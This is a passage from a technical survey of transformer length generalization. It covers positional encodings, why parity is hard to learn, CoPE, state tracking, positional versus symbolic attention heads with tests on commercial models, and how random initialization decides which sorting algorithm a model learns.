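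| Conventional RoPE, best of seven bases | 65 | 98 |
| Conventional sinusoidal, best of seven bases | 90 | 70 |

The constructed RoPE was perfect on both tasks at every length tested. NoPE reached length 41 on the even-length task, but a model that always answered "odd" would also be right at 41 and wrong at 42, so this isn't really extrapolation. Conventional RoPE failed at every base, so changing the rotation speeds in the usual way does not produce a useful period.

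Jerad and colleagues proved that periodic sinusoidal encoding can express exactly the same tasks as periodic RoPE, yet no sinusoidal run learned either task. They suggest that later layers may overwrite position features more easily when the encoding adds them to the token's vector. RoPE avoids this by applying its rotation afresh in each layer. The period was chosen to fit the tasks, so RoPE's success shows that a model can use a suitable period but not that it can discover one.

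A transformer can't compute parity using a periodic positional encoding, whatever the period, at least if its numerical precision is fixed. If the encoding repeats every k positions and the string is divided into blocks of k symbols, every block has the same positional information, so position can't distinguish one block from another. Jerad and colleagues proved that the model can then track only changes that never reverse, such as whether a forbidden block has appeared, which rules out parity because it flips with every 1.

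That is enough for the other two tasks. With k = 2, a full block never changes whether the length is even. For repeated "ab", the block "ab" changes nothing, and any other block permanently rules the string out. But in parity, the block "10" turns an even count into an odd one, and another "10" turns it back. The same happens with longer blocks whenever they contain an odd number of 1s.

### Why parity is hard to learn

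Counting by equal attention doesn't solve parity either. The attention head can compute the fraction of 1s, but the feed-forward network must then switch its answer every time the count rises by one. That takes n switches for n bits, whereas majority takes only one. A network with one hidden layer of h piecewise-linear units can switch at most h + 1 times, so the eight-unit models that Zhu and Chiang used for majority cannot compute parity on strings longer than nine bits, whatever their weights.

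More heads raise the limit only slowly. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), k heads in a single layer can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, allowed a more complex function to read the result, but found that the number of heads multiplied by the function's degree must still grow in proportion to the input length.

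*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for every input length, and constructs a four-layer transformer that can, with or without a causal mask. So when deeper models fail at parity, the cause must be training or numerical precision.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty of parity to its sensitivity. A task's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all strings of a given length. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity equals the length of the string. In majority, flipping one bit changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, so the average grows with the square root of the length.

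| Task | Average sensitivity, 25 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 25 | 101 |
| Majority | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Report the first bit | 1 | 1 |

When a head averages n tokens, flipping one bit changes the result by only 1/n, which is 0.04 for 25 bits and 0.001 for 1,000. The network must amplify this change to reverse its answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a fixed spread and so magnifies small differences between its numbers. Hahn and Rofin proved that in a network computing parity, either the weights or this magnification must grow with input length. This amplification also magnifies small errors in the network's weights.

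To make this precise, they measured how much the output changes when all the weights θ move by a small random step Δ:

sharpness = average of (T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ))²

Here T(x; θ) is the output for input x, and the correct answers are 1 and −1. For a wide network that gives the right answers, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the length, however small the step. For parity this ratio is 1, which equals the squared error of always answering 0. For majority the ratio falls toward 0 as the length grows, so the theorem sets no positive lower limit on sharpness.

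Weights that compute parity are surrounded by weights that don't. Training therefore has to find a very small region of weight space, and even a network that comes close to it will fail once the input is long enough.

Experiments at finite lengths agree with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained separate models for each length from 4 to 30, with ten random initializations, and kept the runs that learned the task. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and for reporting the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In models learning 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the error suddenly fell to zero.

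Transformers also tend to learn less sensitive rules when several rules fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin trained models on some of the inputs and outputs of a random function of 10 bits, which assigns an arbitrary answer to each of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the models' answers followed a less sensitive rule than the true function, especially when the training set was small.

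*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that sensitivity grows in proportion to length not only for parity but also for multiplication, computing a median, and deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. This may partly explain why no encoding made multiplication work without written steps in the experiments by Cho and colleagues.

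The theory describes the limit of very long inputs but does not give the length at which a particular model will fail. The proofs cover models with a single output and no causal mask, whereas most language models have a causal mask. They also describe the set of good solutions but not how training reaches them.

Low sensitivity is not sufficient for extrapolation either. Deciding whether the input's length is even has a sensitivity of 0, because flipping a bit never changes the length, yet NoPE and conventional RoPE failed on that task. Missing positional information is another obstacle.

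*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) strengthens Hahn and Rofin's results by directly analyzing how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function. However, one of its theorems implies, under certain assumptions, that a transformer can't recognize a function on arbitrarily long inputs unless the answer is always the same. That rules out both majority and parity, so the theorem can't explain why models handle majority so much better.

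In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), models trained on bounded versions of majority scored at least 96.8% on longer strings for every bound from 2 to 64, but models trained on a bounded version of parity, which accepts strings with an even number of a's up to a maximum, did not extrapolate. The result agrees with a prediction based on C-RASP, a small programming language for computations that transformers can carry out at every length.

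### Counting chosen tokens

Ordinary positional encodings measure distance in tokens, but a task may require distance in other units, such as sentences or commands. Suppose an attention head has to find the most recent x in a string of x's and y's. It scores x 10 points higher than y based on content, and subtracts 0.5 points for each token of distance. Nearby x's then correctly score higher than distant ones, but once the last x is more than 20 tokens back, a y at the current position scores higher still. A smaller penalty extends the range but makes it harder to distinguish the last x from the one before it.

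Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, let the model choose which tokens to count. Their method, CoPE, computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each earlier token j, based on its content, and adds up the gates from token i to the current token t:

g(t, j) = sigmoid(q_t · k_j)

p(t, i) = g(t, i) + g(t, i + 1) + … + g(t, t)

A sigmoid keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and a token's position p is the sum of the gates from that token to the current one. If every gate is 1, p is the ordinary distance plus one. If the gates are 1 for x's and 0 for everything else, the last x gets position 1 and the one before it position 2, however many y's lie between them. The model learns a vector for each whole-number position and blends the two nearest vectors when p is a fraction. Each head computes its own gates, so one head can count words while another counts paragraphs.

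The researchers tested CoPE on two tasks in which irrelevant tokens separate the relevant ones. In the flip-flop task, a model reads commands to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the last bit written. In selective copying, it must copy 256 tokens while skipping blanks. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Task | Absolute | RoPE | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop, as in training | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
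| Flip-flop, more ignored bits | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Selective copying, 256 blanks as in training | 16.9 | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Selective copying, 128 blanks | 25.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Selective copying, 512 blanks | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A third task required counting. The model read commands to set a variable to zero, add one to it or do nothing, then reported its value, which never exceeded 10. With one variable, CoPE made no errors and a relative encoding erred 1.1% of the time. When "do nothing" became more common, so that the relevant commands were farther apart, CoPE's error rate stayed at 0.0% and the relative encoding's rose to 8.8%. When it became rarer, the error rate was 4.0% for CoPE and 34.1% for the relative encoding. With five variables to track, even CoPE erred 7.4% of the time on ordinary inputs.

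These results support the idea that measuring distance in better units helps. Unlike RoPE with a constructed period, CoPE did not require its designers to specify which tokens mattered. But its extrapolation on the flip-flop task got worse at some model sizes. On Wikipedia text, its perplexity was only slightly lower than that of the relative encoding (23.5 against 23.8).

Counting the right tokens would still not guarantee correct parity at every length. A CoPE head could count the 1s and learn a vector for each count that marks it as odd or even, but it would have no trained vectors for counts above the largest in training. Small errors in the gates would also add up. If each 1 contributed 0.99 instead of 1, a hundred of them would count as 99, giving odd instead of even.

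### Two ways of tracking a state

Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, in which a model must follow a state that changes step by step. Parity has two states, and each 1 switches between them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies state-tracking problems by how the state changes. The flip-flop task is in one of the easier classes because each new bit replaces the old one.

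*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied the harder problem of following the order of three or five objects through a series of shuffles. Many other state-tracking tasks can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects. The researchers trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 shuffles to predict the current order after each shuffle. The models learned one of two algorithms.

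The associative algorithm combines neighboring shuffles instead of working through the steps one at a time. One layer merges them in pairs, the next merges the pairs into groups of four, and so on, so seven layers can cover 128 steps.

In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute whether the overall shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. This parity is the same for every series of swaps that produces a given order. For example, if ABC becomes BAC, then BCA, then CBA, that takes three swaps, so the final order must be one of the three odd ones: BAC, ACB or CBA. Later layers find the right one among the remaining orders by combining shuffles as in the associative algorithm.

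Li, Guo and Andreas identified the algorithms by replacing vectors inside the network and training probes to read the order and its parity from each layer. In parity-associative models, some early heads attended specifically to odd shuffles, but the researchers found no such heads in associative models. They caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but do not prove that a model follows it exactly.

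Both the associative and the parity-associative models were nearly perfect up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally extrapolated better, and their accuracy on the order and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length. The parity-associative models still got parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong, so their parity shortcut extrapolated further than the method they used to find the rest of the answer. Limited depth doesn't explain the early failure, because each additional layer can double the number of steps that the associative algorithm covers.

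These models learned parity on 100-step sequences, although Hahn and Rofin found it very hard for transformers to learn. One likely reason is that the models had to answer after every step, so each training sequence also contained many short, easy problems.

The algorithm a model learned depended on more than the task. Changing only the order of the training data could switch it, while model size mattered little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the other if they had not. GPT-2 uses learned absolute encoding and Pythia uses RoPE, but the families also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

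A preliminary task could change which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models trained first to predict only parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even when pretraining would otherwise have led them to the associative one. New models trained first on artificial documents in which some shuffles tended to occur together always learned the associative algorithm. Documents made of random shuffles had no such effect. Training data can thus determine which of two algorithms a model learns when both fit the same examples, and this affects how well the model extrapolates.

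### Absorbing written steps

Writing out intermediate results makes state tracking much easier. For parity, a model can write the running answer after each bit, so each answer depends only on the previous answer and one more bit. The sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the input is. Hahn and Rofin found that when a model wrote these steps, sharpness remained low even at lengths around 300.

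Written steps take time to generate, so *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network can absorb them into its weights. The main task was adding a series of numbers modulo n, which is parity when n = 2. The researchers first trained models to write every running total, then removed the totals from the training data one at a time until the models had to answer immediately. They counted a run as a success if its accuracy exceeded 95%.

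Four-layer models trained from the start to answer immediately failed on sequences of 15 to 25 numbers, while those that wrote out every step succeeded. After learning to do the steps internally, many models answered correctly without writing them out, and in some cases a single layer was enough.

The absorbed procedure was less robust, however. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the models on inputs of the same length whose numbers had unusually high or low totals. Models that wrote out their steps did almost as well on these as on ordinary inputs, but far fewer of the models that had absorbed the steps passed this test. In two runs that the researchers followed closely, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell progressively as they removed more steps. Deeper networks reduced the problem for n = 2 but not for n = 3 or 5.

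Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward network has to compute remainders for many numbers at once and does not learn to do so reliably from typical inputs. This could happen because typical inputs rarely produce very low or very high totals. If 25 numbers are chosen at random, each 0, 1 or 2, their total lies between 17 and 33 about 96% of the time. A network that adds up the numbers but has learned the right remainder only for common totals would score well on ordinary inputs and fail on a total of 45.

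Two other findings suggest that the models don't simply carry out the written steps inside their layers. For a fixed number of weights, wider networks absorbed the steps more often than deeper ones. Prime values of n were also harder. Models had more trouble with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16. A network can find a remainder modulo 15 by computing the remainders modulo 3 and 5 in parallel, but a prime can't be split this way. The researchers proved that the split allows a smaller network for numbers like 15, but they only conjecture that it explains the difference in training.

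They also proved that a simplified one-layer model can learn to carry out the steps of a parity task correctly on every input of a given length. The task was to find the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. But the model in the proof has a fixed, built-in function that returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, so it only has to learn which bits to add. The models in the experiments had to learn that function too, and Tsilivis and colleagues consider this the main reason the models' accuracy fell on unusual inputs.

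## Following pointers by distance and by name

A transformer can find a token by its distance or by its content, and when both lead to the same token, it is hard to tell which one the model is using. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a pair of tasks that share the same structure. The model follows a chain of pointers, tokens that specify where to look next, until it reaches the answer. Each pointer gives a distance in the number task and a name in the letter task.

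### Two tasks with one structure

In the number task, the input consists of letters followed by numbers. The model starts at the last token, steps back that many places, and repeats this until it lands on a letter. For example:

p k t m 4 3 6 2

The last token is 2, so the model steps back two places and lands on the 3. From there it steps back three places and lands on t, the answer.

In the letter task, every token is a pair of characters. The second letter of a pair names the first letter of the next pair to visit, and the chain ends at a pair that contains a number:

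a4 c2 f1 h3 bh gf ec dg

The last pair is dg, so the model looks for the pair that begins with g and finds gf. It then looks for the pair that begins with f and finds f1, the answer. Both chains visit the eighth, sixth and third positions.

Urrutia and colleagues trained one model for each task on 432,000 inputs of 17 tokens. Each input had eight possible answers, eight pointers and a final pointer where the chain started. The chains had one to four steps. The models used RoPE and had 12 layers, with only one attention head per layer to make it easier to see what each head did.

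### The swap test

Positional attention heads select tokens by position, while symbolic heads select them by content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proposed telling them apart by swapping two tokens and checking whether the attention stays in place or moves with the tokens.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to position 3 and 0.1 to position 6, and the tokens at these positions trade places. If position 3 still gets 0.9, the head is positional on this input. If the 0.9 moves to position 6, the head is symbolic. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two weights before and after the swap, which is 1 if nothing changed. The symbolic score is calculated the same way, but with the earlier weights in reverse order. For a perfectly positional head, this is the similarity between (0.9, 0.1) and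 (0.1, 0.9), which is 0.22. The final scores average over many swaps and count a swap more heavily if the two weights were far apart.

A head that spreads its attention evenly gets 1 on both scores, because swapping equal weights changes nothing. The 2025 paper proves that no other head does. The variance of a head's attention scores is at most the sum of its average squared departures from positional and from symbolic behavior. If both departures are small, the attention scores must be nearly equal.

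In a one-layer model, a purely symbolic head can't follow a pointer by distance, because swapping two letters can change the right answer but not the head's output. A purely positional head can't follow a pointer by name, because it keeps attending to the same position after the named token moves.

The speed of rotation in RoPE affects which kind of head a model can learn. In their 2025 paper, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models, each with a single rotation speed. The models learned to report the symbol at a stated position only if the rotation was fairly fast, and to find a named symbol only if the rotation was slow.

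### What emerged in training

At the start of training, attention in the 12-layer models was nearly even, so both scores were high. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become "pure", with one score high and the other low. The model for the number task had both positional and symbolic heads, while the model for the letter task had only symbolic ones. The models' rotation speeds fit this pattern. In the number model, the dominant speeds averaged about 0.9 to 1 radian per position in the first four layers and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, they were below 0.006 in all but the first two layers.

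The models mostly worked from the answer toward the end of the input. In the number example above, the 3 attends to t in the first layer and copies it. The final 2 attends to the 3 but copies nothing, because the head copies only letters. In the next layer, the position that held the 3 now holds t, so the final 2 can copy t from there. Symbolic heads in later layers then keep the answer in place.

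In the letter task, a head copies the pair it attends to. After one layer, gf has become f1 and dg has become gf. In the second layer, the last position attends to a pair that begins with f and copies it, becoming f1.

The number model learned one-step chains first, then chains of two, three and four steps, as more positional heads appeared. The letter model learned all four lengths at nearly the same time. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to a symbolic head in the final layer, because the model needed this head for every chain and it formed last. They inferred the heads' roles from attention patterns and the timing of changes in one model per task, so another random seed might produce different roles.

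### How far apart the scores can be

Urrutia and colleagues then showed that a single head with one rotating pair of dimensions can carry out each kind of step. For the number task, every token has the same key, and a token with the number s has a query turned back by s steps. If the query is at position n, its score for position j is

score(n, j) = cos((n − j − s)θ)

where θ is the rotation per position. The score peaks at j = n − s, exactly s places back. This is the fixed-distance head described earlier, except that the distance now comes from the token itself. To copy only letters, the head gives numbers a value of zero and gives each letter a value of twice its embedding. When the layer adds the result to the token's own vector, the letter outweighs the number two to one.

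For the letter task, the construction spaces the alphabet evenly around a circle, with an angle ω between neighboring letters. With eight letters, ω is 2π/8, or 0.785 radians. The key contains the first letter of a pair and the query contains the second. If these are letters number a and b of the alphabet, the score is

score(n, j) = cos((a − b)ω + (n − j)θ)

With θ = 0, position has no effect. The right letter scores 1 and its neighbors on the circle score 0.71, whatever the length of the input. A small θ changes these scores only slightly over short distances.

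A head can distinguish the right token only if its score is clearly above the second-best. Urrutia and colleagues call this gap the discrepancy and derived upper bounds for it at input length n:

indexing gap ≤ min(1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²)

retrieval gap ≤ 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

The first term for indexing comes from the token next to the right one, which is only one rotation away. The second comes from a counting argument. If the circle is divided into n equal arcs, two of the n + 1 angles reached after 0, 1, 2 and up to n rotations must fall in the same arc. Some number of steps therefore comes within 2π/n of a whole number of turns, and a token that many places from the right one scores almost as high. If the right token is near the middle of the input, that other token may lie outside it, and the bound is then up to about four times higher. The danger in retrieval is that rotation over a long distance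 cancels the angle between two letters.

The table gives the bounds for θ = 0.8 in indexing and θ = 0.0027 in retrieval. These values of θ are close to the speeds in one layer of each trained model.

| Input length | Indexing gap, at most | Retrieval gap, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.13 |

The actual indexing gap can be much smaller than the bound. Eight steps of 0.8 radians total 6.4 radians, just over a full turn, so a token eight places from the right one scores 0.993, compared with 1 for the right token.

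The comparison also depends on alphabet size. The letter task used 8 letters, but the number task used 120 letter tokens. With 120 letters on the circle, the retrieval gap would be at most 0.0014 even without rotation, which is less than the indexing bound at length 100. The retrieval gap would still not shrink as the input grew, and a real head has more than two dimensions to keep letters apart.

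### Longer inputs

The researchers tested extrapolation by adding tokens to the beginning of the input, before the part that contained the answer. This left the chain of pointers and the distance to the answer unchanged. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to length 850, 50 times the training length, but the model for the number task barely extrapolated.

The bounds correctly predict which task extrapolates better, but not how far the model extrapolates. The retrieval bound reaches zero at a length of about 291, where a wrong letter can tie with the right one, yet the trained model was still accurate at 850. One likely reason is that its heads could combine 64 rotation speeds, some much slower than 0.0027.

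Having several speeds should help with indexing too, and the fixed-distance heads described earlier kept working at three times their training length. But those heads had to learn only one distance, while the heads in the number task had to handle many and pass the result through up to four steps. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters most. Attention dilution affects both tasks, so it can't by itself explain why only one extrapolates.

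### The same tasks in GPT and Claude

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The prompts explained the rules and included worked examples, and the models had to answer at once, with reasoning switched off. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs.

| Length | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Sonnet 3.7, number | Sonnet 3.7, letter |
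|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

At length 32, every model scored below 0.5 on the number task and at least 0.88 on the letter task. At length 100, every model scored below 0.1 on the number task and above 0.65 on the letter task.

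GPT 5.4 provides the clearest comparison because it did about equally well on both tasks at length 12, where the other two models were already much worse at the number task. The choice of models also favored the letter task, because a model had to score at least 85% on that task at length 16 to be included. This excluded GPT 4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The number task had no such requirement.

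These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The bounds describe heads with a single RoPE speed, and the positional encodings of these three models are not public. An input of 300 tokens is also short for a large language model, so this test, unlike the experiment with the 12-layer models, doesn't measure extrapolation beyond the training lengths.

Tokenization could explain part of the difference. If a model's tokens don't match the items in the list, stepping back ten items may span a varying number of tokens. *CharBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy at locating a character drops sharply as the token containing it gets longer. The prompts for the pointer tasks had spaces between items, which should reduce this problem. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) uses separators for the same reason.

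Training data is a stronger rival explanation, because the number task always counts from the end and ordinary text may give models little practice in counting backward. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for the nth item from the start or the end of a short list. With 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start but only 16.1% when counting from the end. Both questions ask for an item by position, so positional retrieval can't be the whole difficulty.

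Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on questions about position, and its accuracy at backward indexing in Python lists rose from 17% to 71%. Fine-tuning didn't change the architecture or encoding, so much of the original weakness came from training. Reasoning also helped some models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy on questions about position rose from 63% to 94% when it could write up to 256 tokens before answering.

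### Changing only the encoding

*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that the encoding matters, from a controlled experiment that combined both kinds of pointer in one task. The model had to find a named character and then step a given distance from it. In "kRbTzm", for example, the pointer "z, −2" leads to b. The researchers trained transformers that differed only in their positional encoding on a million examples, with strings of 20 to 40 characters.

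Accuracy was 11% with RoPE, 10% with learned absolute encoding, and 2% with sinusoidal encoding. Applying RoPE to only half the dimensions gave 29%, and applying ALiBi to only half the heads gave 27%. The researchers' own encoding, PoPE, reached 95%.

PoPE changes how content enters the score. In RoPE, each pair of dimensions in a query or key is an arrow with a length and an angle, and the score for one pair is

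|q| · |k| · cos((i − t)θ + angle of k − angle of q)

In RoPE, the angles depend on content, so a change in content can shift the distance at which the score peaks. In PoPE, content sets only the lengths, and the angles depend only on position and a learned constant, so a head can match content and position separately. The shift in RoPE can also be useful, as in the indexing construction above, which stores the number in the angle of the query. The test strings were no longer than the training strings, so the result shows what a model can learn from a million examples but doesn't measure how it extrapolates.

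Replacing distances with names can also avoid the problem. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) places matching anchor tokens before items that belong together, much like the index hints for addition. The anchors helped a pretrained model extrapolate after fine-tuning, but did not help models trained from scratch.

### Position and content in ordinary sentences

Language models often have a choice between position and content. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how they answer questions about a list of people and the foods they love. They used pairs of prompts like these:

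| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The first prompt asks what Tim loves, and the second asks what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on the second prompt and saved the vector at its last token, just before the layer that retrieves the answer. They then inserted it into the model's run on the first prompt. If the vector contains a position, the model should answer "jam", the food in second place. If it contains the name Ann, the model should answer "ale". The answer "pie" would mean that the vector contains a pointer to the food itself. The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

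The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes before the word in the question, as in "Who loves pie?" The causal mask prevents the token "Ann" from storing any information about "pie", which comes later, so the model can't find Ann by searching for a name with "pie" attached. An earlier step has to identify the right name and create a pointer to it. To check that the vector contained a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers changed the answer in the second prompt to a food that was absent from the first, and the inserted vector no longer produced that answer.

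Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, position determined the answer mainly at the ends of the list. With 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle, and many of the other answers came from neighboring groups. A mixture of a broad peak around the right position and sharp peaks for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms predicted Gemma-2-2b's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely.

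The positional signal weakens even in short lists. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes an intervention that redirects a model to another fact by changing the stored order of mention. In a Qwen model, it worked 75.6% of the time with four facts and 33.7% with eight. It worked best for the first fact. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the test from *Mixing Mechanisms* to study how positional encoding affects how much models rely on position versus content.

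As in the pointer experiments, position becomes less reliable as lists grow. But retrieval by content can weaken too. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one gained slightly, even though its signal became more blurred. This filler pushed the answers farther from the question, whereas the extra tokens in the 12-layer experiment came before the answer and left its distance unchanged. RoPE could be responsible, because even slow rotation eventually disturbs a match by content, but the researchers did not test this.

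## Sorting, where the random start decides the algorithm

Shuffling a list doesn't change its sorted order, so sorting is a good task for finding out what besides positional encoding determines the algorithm a transformer learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained models without positional encoding on the same data in the same order. The models had the same architecture and differed only in their random initial weights. Some learned one algorithm and some learned another. Both algorithms sorted lists of the training length, but only one worked on longer lists.

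### Two algorithms from the same data

The input is a list of 16 different random numbers, typically between 1 and 256, followed by a separator. The model then writes the numbers in increasing order. With four numbers, a complete sequence looks like this:

9 2 14 5 | 2 5 9 14

After writing 5, the model must find the smallest number in the list larger than 5, which is 9. Each model has a causal mask and two layers with one attention head each. One layer is enough to sort lists of the training length, so the second isn't needed at that length.

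To test whether a trained model used its spare layer, Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer and measured accuracy again. The share of lists sorted correctly stayed near 100% in some models and fell to about 0% in the rest. They call a model single-stage if it still works without that layer and two-stage if it doesn't. Removing the first attention layer broke every model.

In a single-stage model, the current number attends to several larger numbers at once. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention. The model often answers correctly even when a wrong number receives the most attention, so the feed-forward networks probably pick the answer from these candidates.

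In a two-stage model, only about 1.5 numbers receive that much attention in either layer. The correct next number gets the most attention about 86% of the time in the first layer and 99.5% in the second. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer sets a rough upper limit for the search. If the current number is 40 and the first layer attends to 60, the second layer only has to search between 40 and 60.

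An intervention supports this explanation. With 250 as the current number, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number of their choice. The second layer's attention then usually peaked between 250 and the chosen number. The peak rose as they raised the chosen number, then leveled off at about 300.

### Why longer lists separate them

Longer lists contain numbers that are closer together. If a list has K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbors in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the chance that a gap is exactly 1 is K/N. For N = 256:

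| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Single-stage models can't reliably sort a run of consecutive numbers, even at the training length. A list of 256 numbers always consists of such a run, but a random list of 16 almost never does, so ordinary tests don't reveal the weakness.

Two-stage models can sort these runs, apparently because their layers specialize. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most of these models could no longer sort whole lists, but they still found the next number every time if it was 1 larger. The researchers also redirected one layer's attention to a wrong number to see whether the output followed. At a gap of 1, redirecting either layer could change the answer. At a gap of 20, redirecting the second layer nearly always changed it, while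 redirecting the first layer's direct contribution almost never did.

The specialization probably explains extrapolation better than the upper limit. The 99.5% figure describes typical gaps at the training length, and the second layer stops following the limit when the next number is very close, as it usually is in long lists. The first layer matters most in those cases, and it stays more focused in two-stage models. At eight times the training length, it gives more than 4% of its attention to each of 3.1 numbers on average, compared with 8.7 in single-stage models.

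Changing the training length also changed which gaps the models could handle. Two-stage models trained on lists of four numbers never extrapolated perfectly, while all those trained on 16 or more numbers extrapolated almost perfectly. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 numbers, where small gaps are common, could sort consecutive runs. But models trained on longer lists failed at smaller maximum gaps, because they had rarely seen large ones.

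Whether single-stage models fail also depends on the number of heads per layer. With two heads per layer, all the models extrapolated, including single-stage and one-layer models. With four layers of one head each, only the models that used more than the first layer succeeded on longer lists. So the models may need a second working head, in the same layer or a later one, rather than a second stage. Gatmiry and colleagues did not work out what the two heads in a single layer do.

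### Steering by initialization

A designer can choose between the two algorithms by changing the initialization scale, the standard deviation of the random starting weights. With a scale of 0.01 in both layers and numbers up to 128, 26% of 100 models learned the two-stage algorithm. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%.

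One likely reason is that a layer with larger initial weights learns sooner. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned much, little error is left for the second to reduce. Steered models mostly extrapolated like others of their type, but some did worse when the second layer's scale was too large.

The difficulty of the task also affects which algorithm a model learns. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, all models with 32-dimensional embeddings were two-stage and none with 80-dimensional embeddings were. Models seem to learn to use the second layer when the first can't easily distinguish the numbers.

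### Finding the minimum, and what counts as simple

If "simple" means using fewer layers, the sorting models contradict the common assumption in machine learning that training favors simple solutions and that these generalize better. But when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find only the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models extrapolated better.

In this task, the numbers went up to 4,096 and could repeat. Two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage models handled those lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers. Repeats are hard because of attention dilution. If the minimum has the score a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has the score a₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

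a₁ − a₂ > log n

For 20 copies, the difference must exceed 3.0. But repeats remain fairly uncommon even in longer lists. Among 128 random numbers, any given number has only about a 3% chance of occurring again, so the weakness of the single-stage models matters less.

In a third task, the model received a set of coins and an amount, and had to keep subtracting the largest coin that fit. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and an amount of 30, the correct output is 18, 6, 1, 0. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to extrapolate better, but the link was weaker than in sorting, and many models fell between the two types.

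The number of layers a model uses is therefore a poor guide to how well it extrapolates. It may also be a poor measure of simplicity, since a single-stage sorter needs its feed-forward networks to choose among more candidates. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* measures simplicity by the length of a program for the task, but this can't explain the split either, because both types of model perform the same task.

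It is more useful to ask which inputs an algorithm gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as lists get longer. A tester who knows an algorithm's weak point can expose it with a short list, such as sixteen consecutive numbers for a single-stage sorter.

### Must the positional encoding go?

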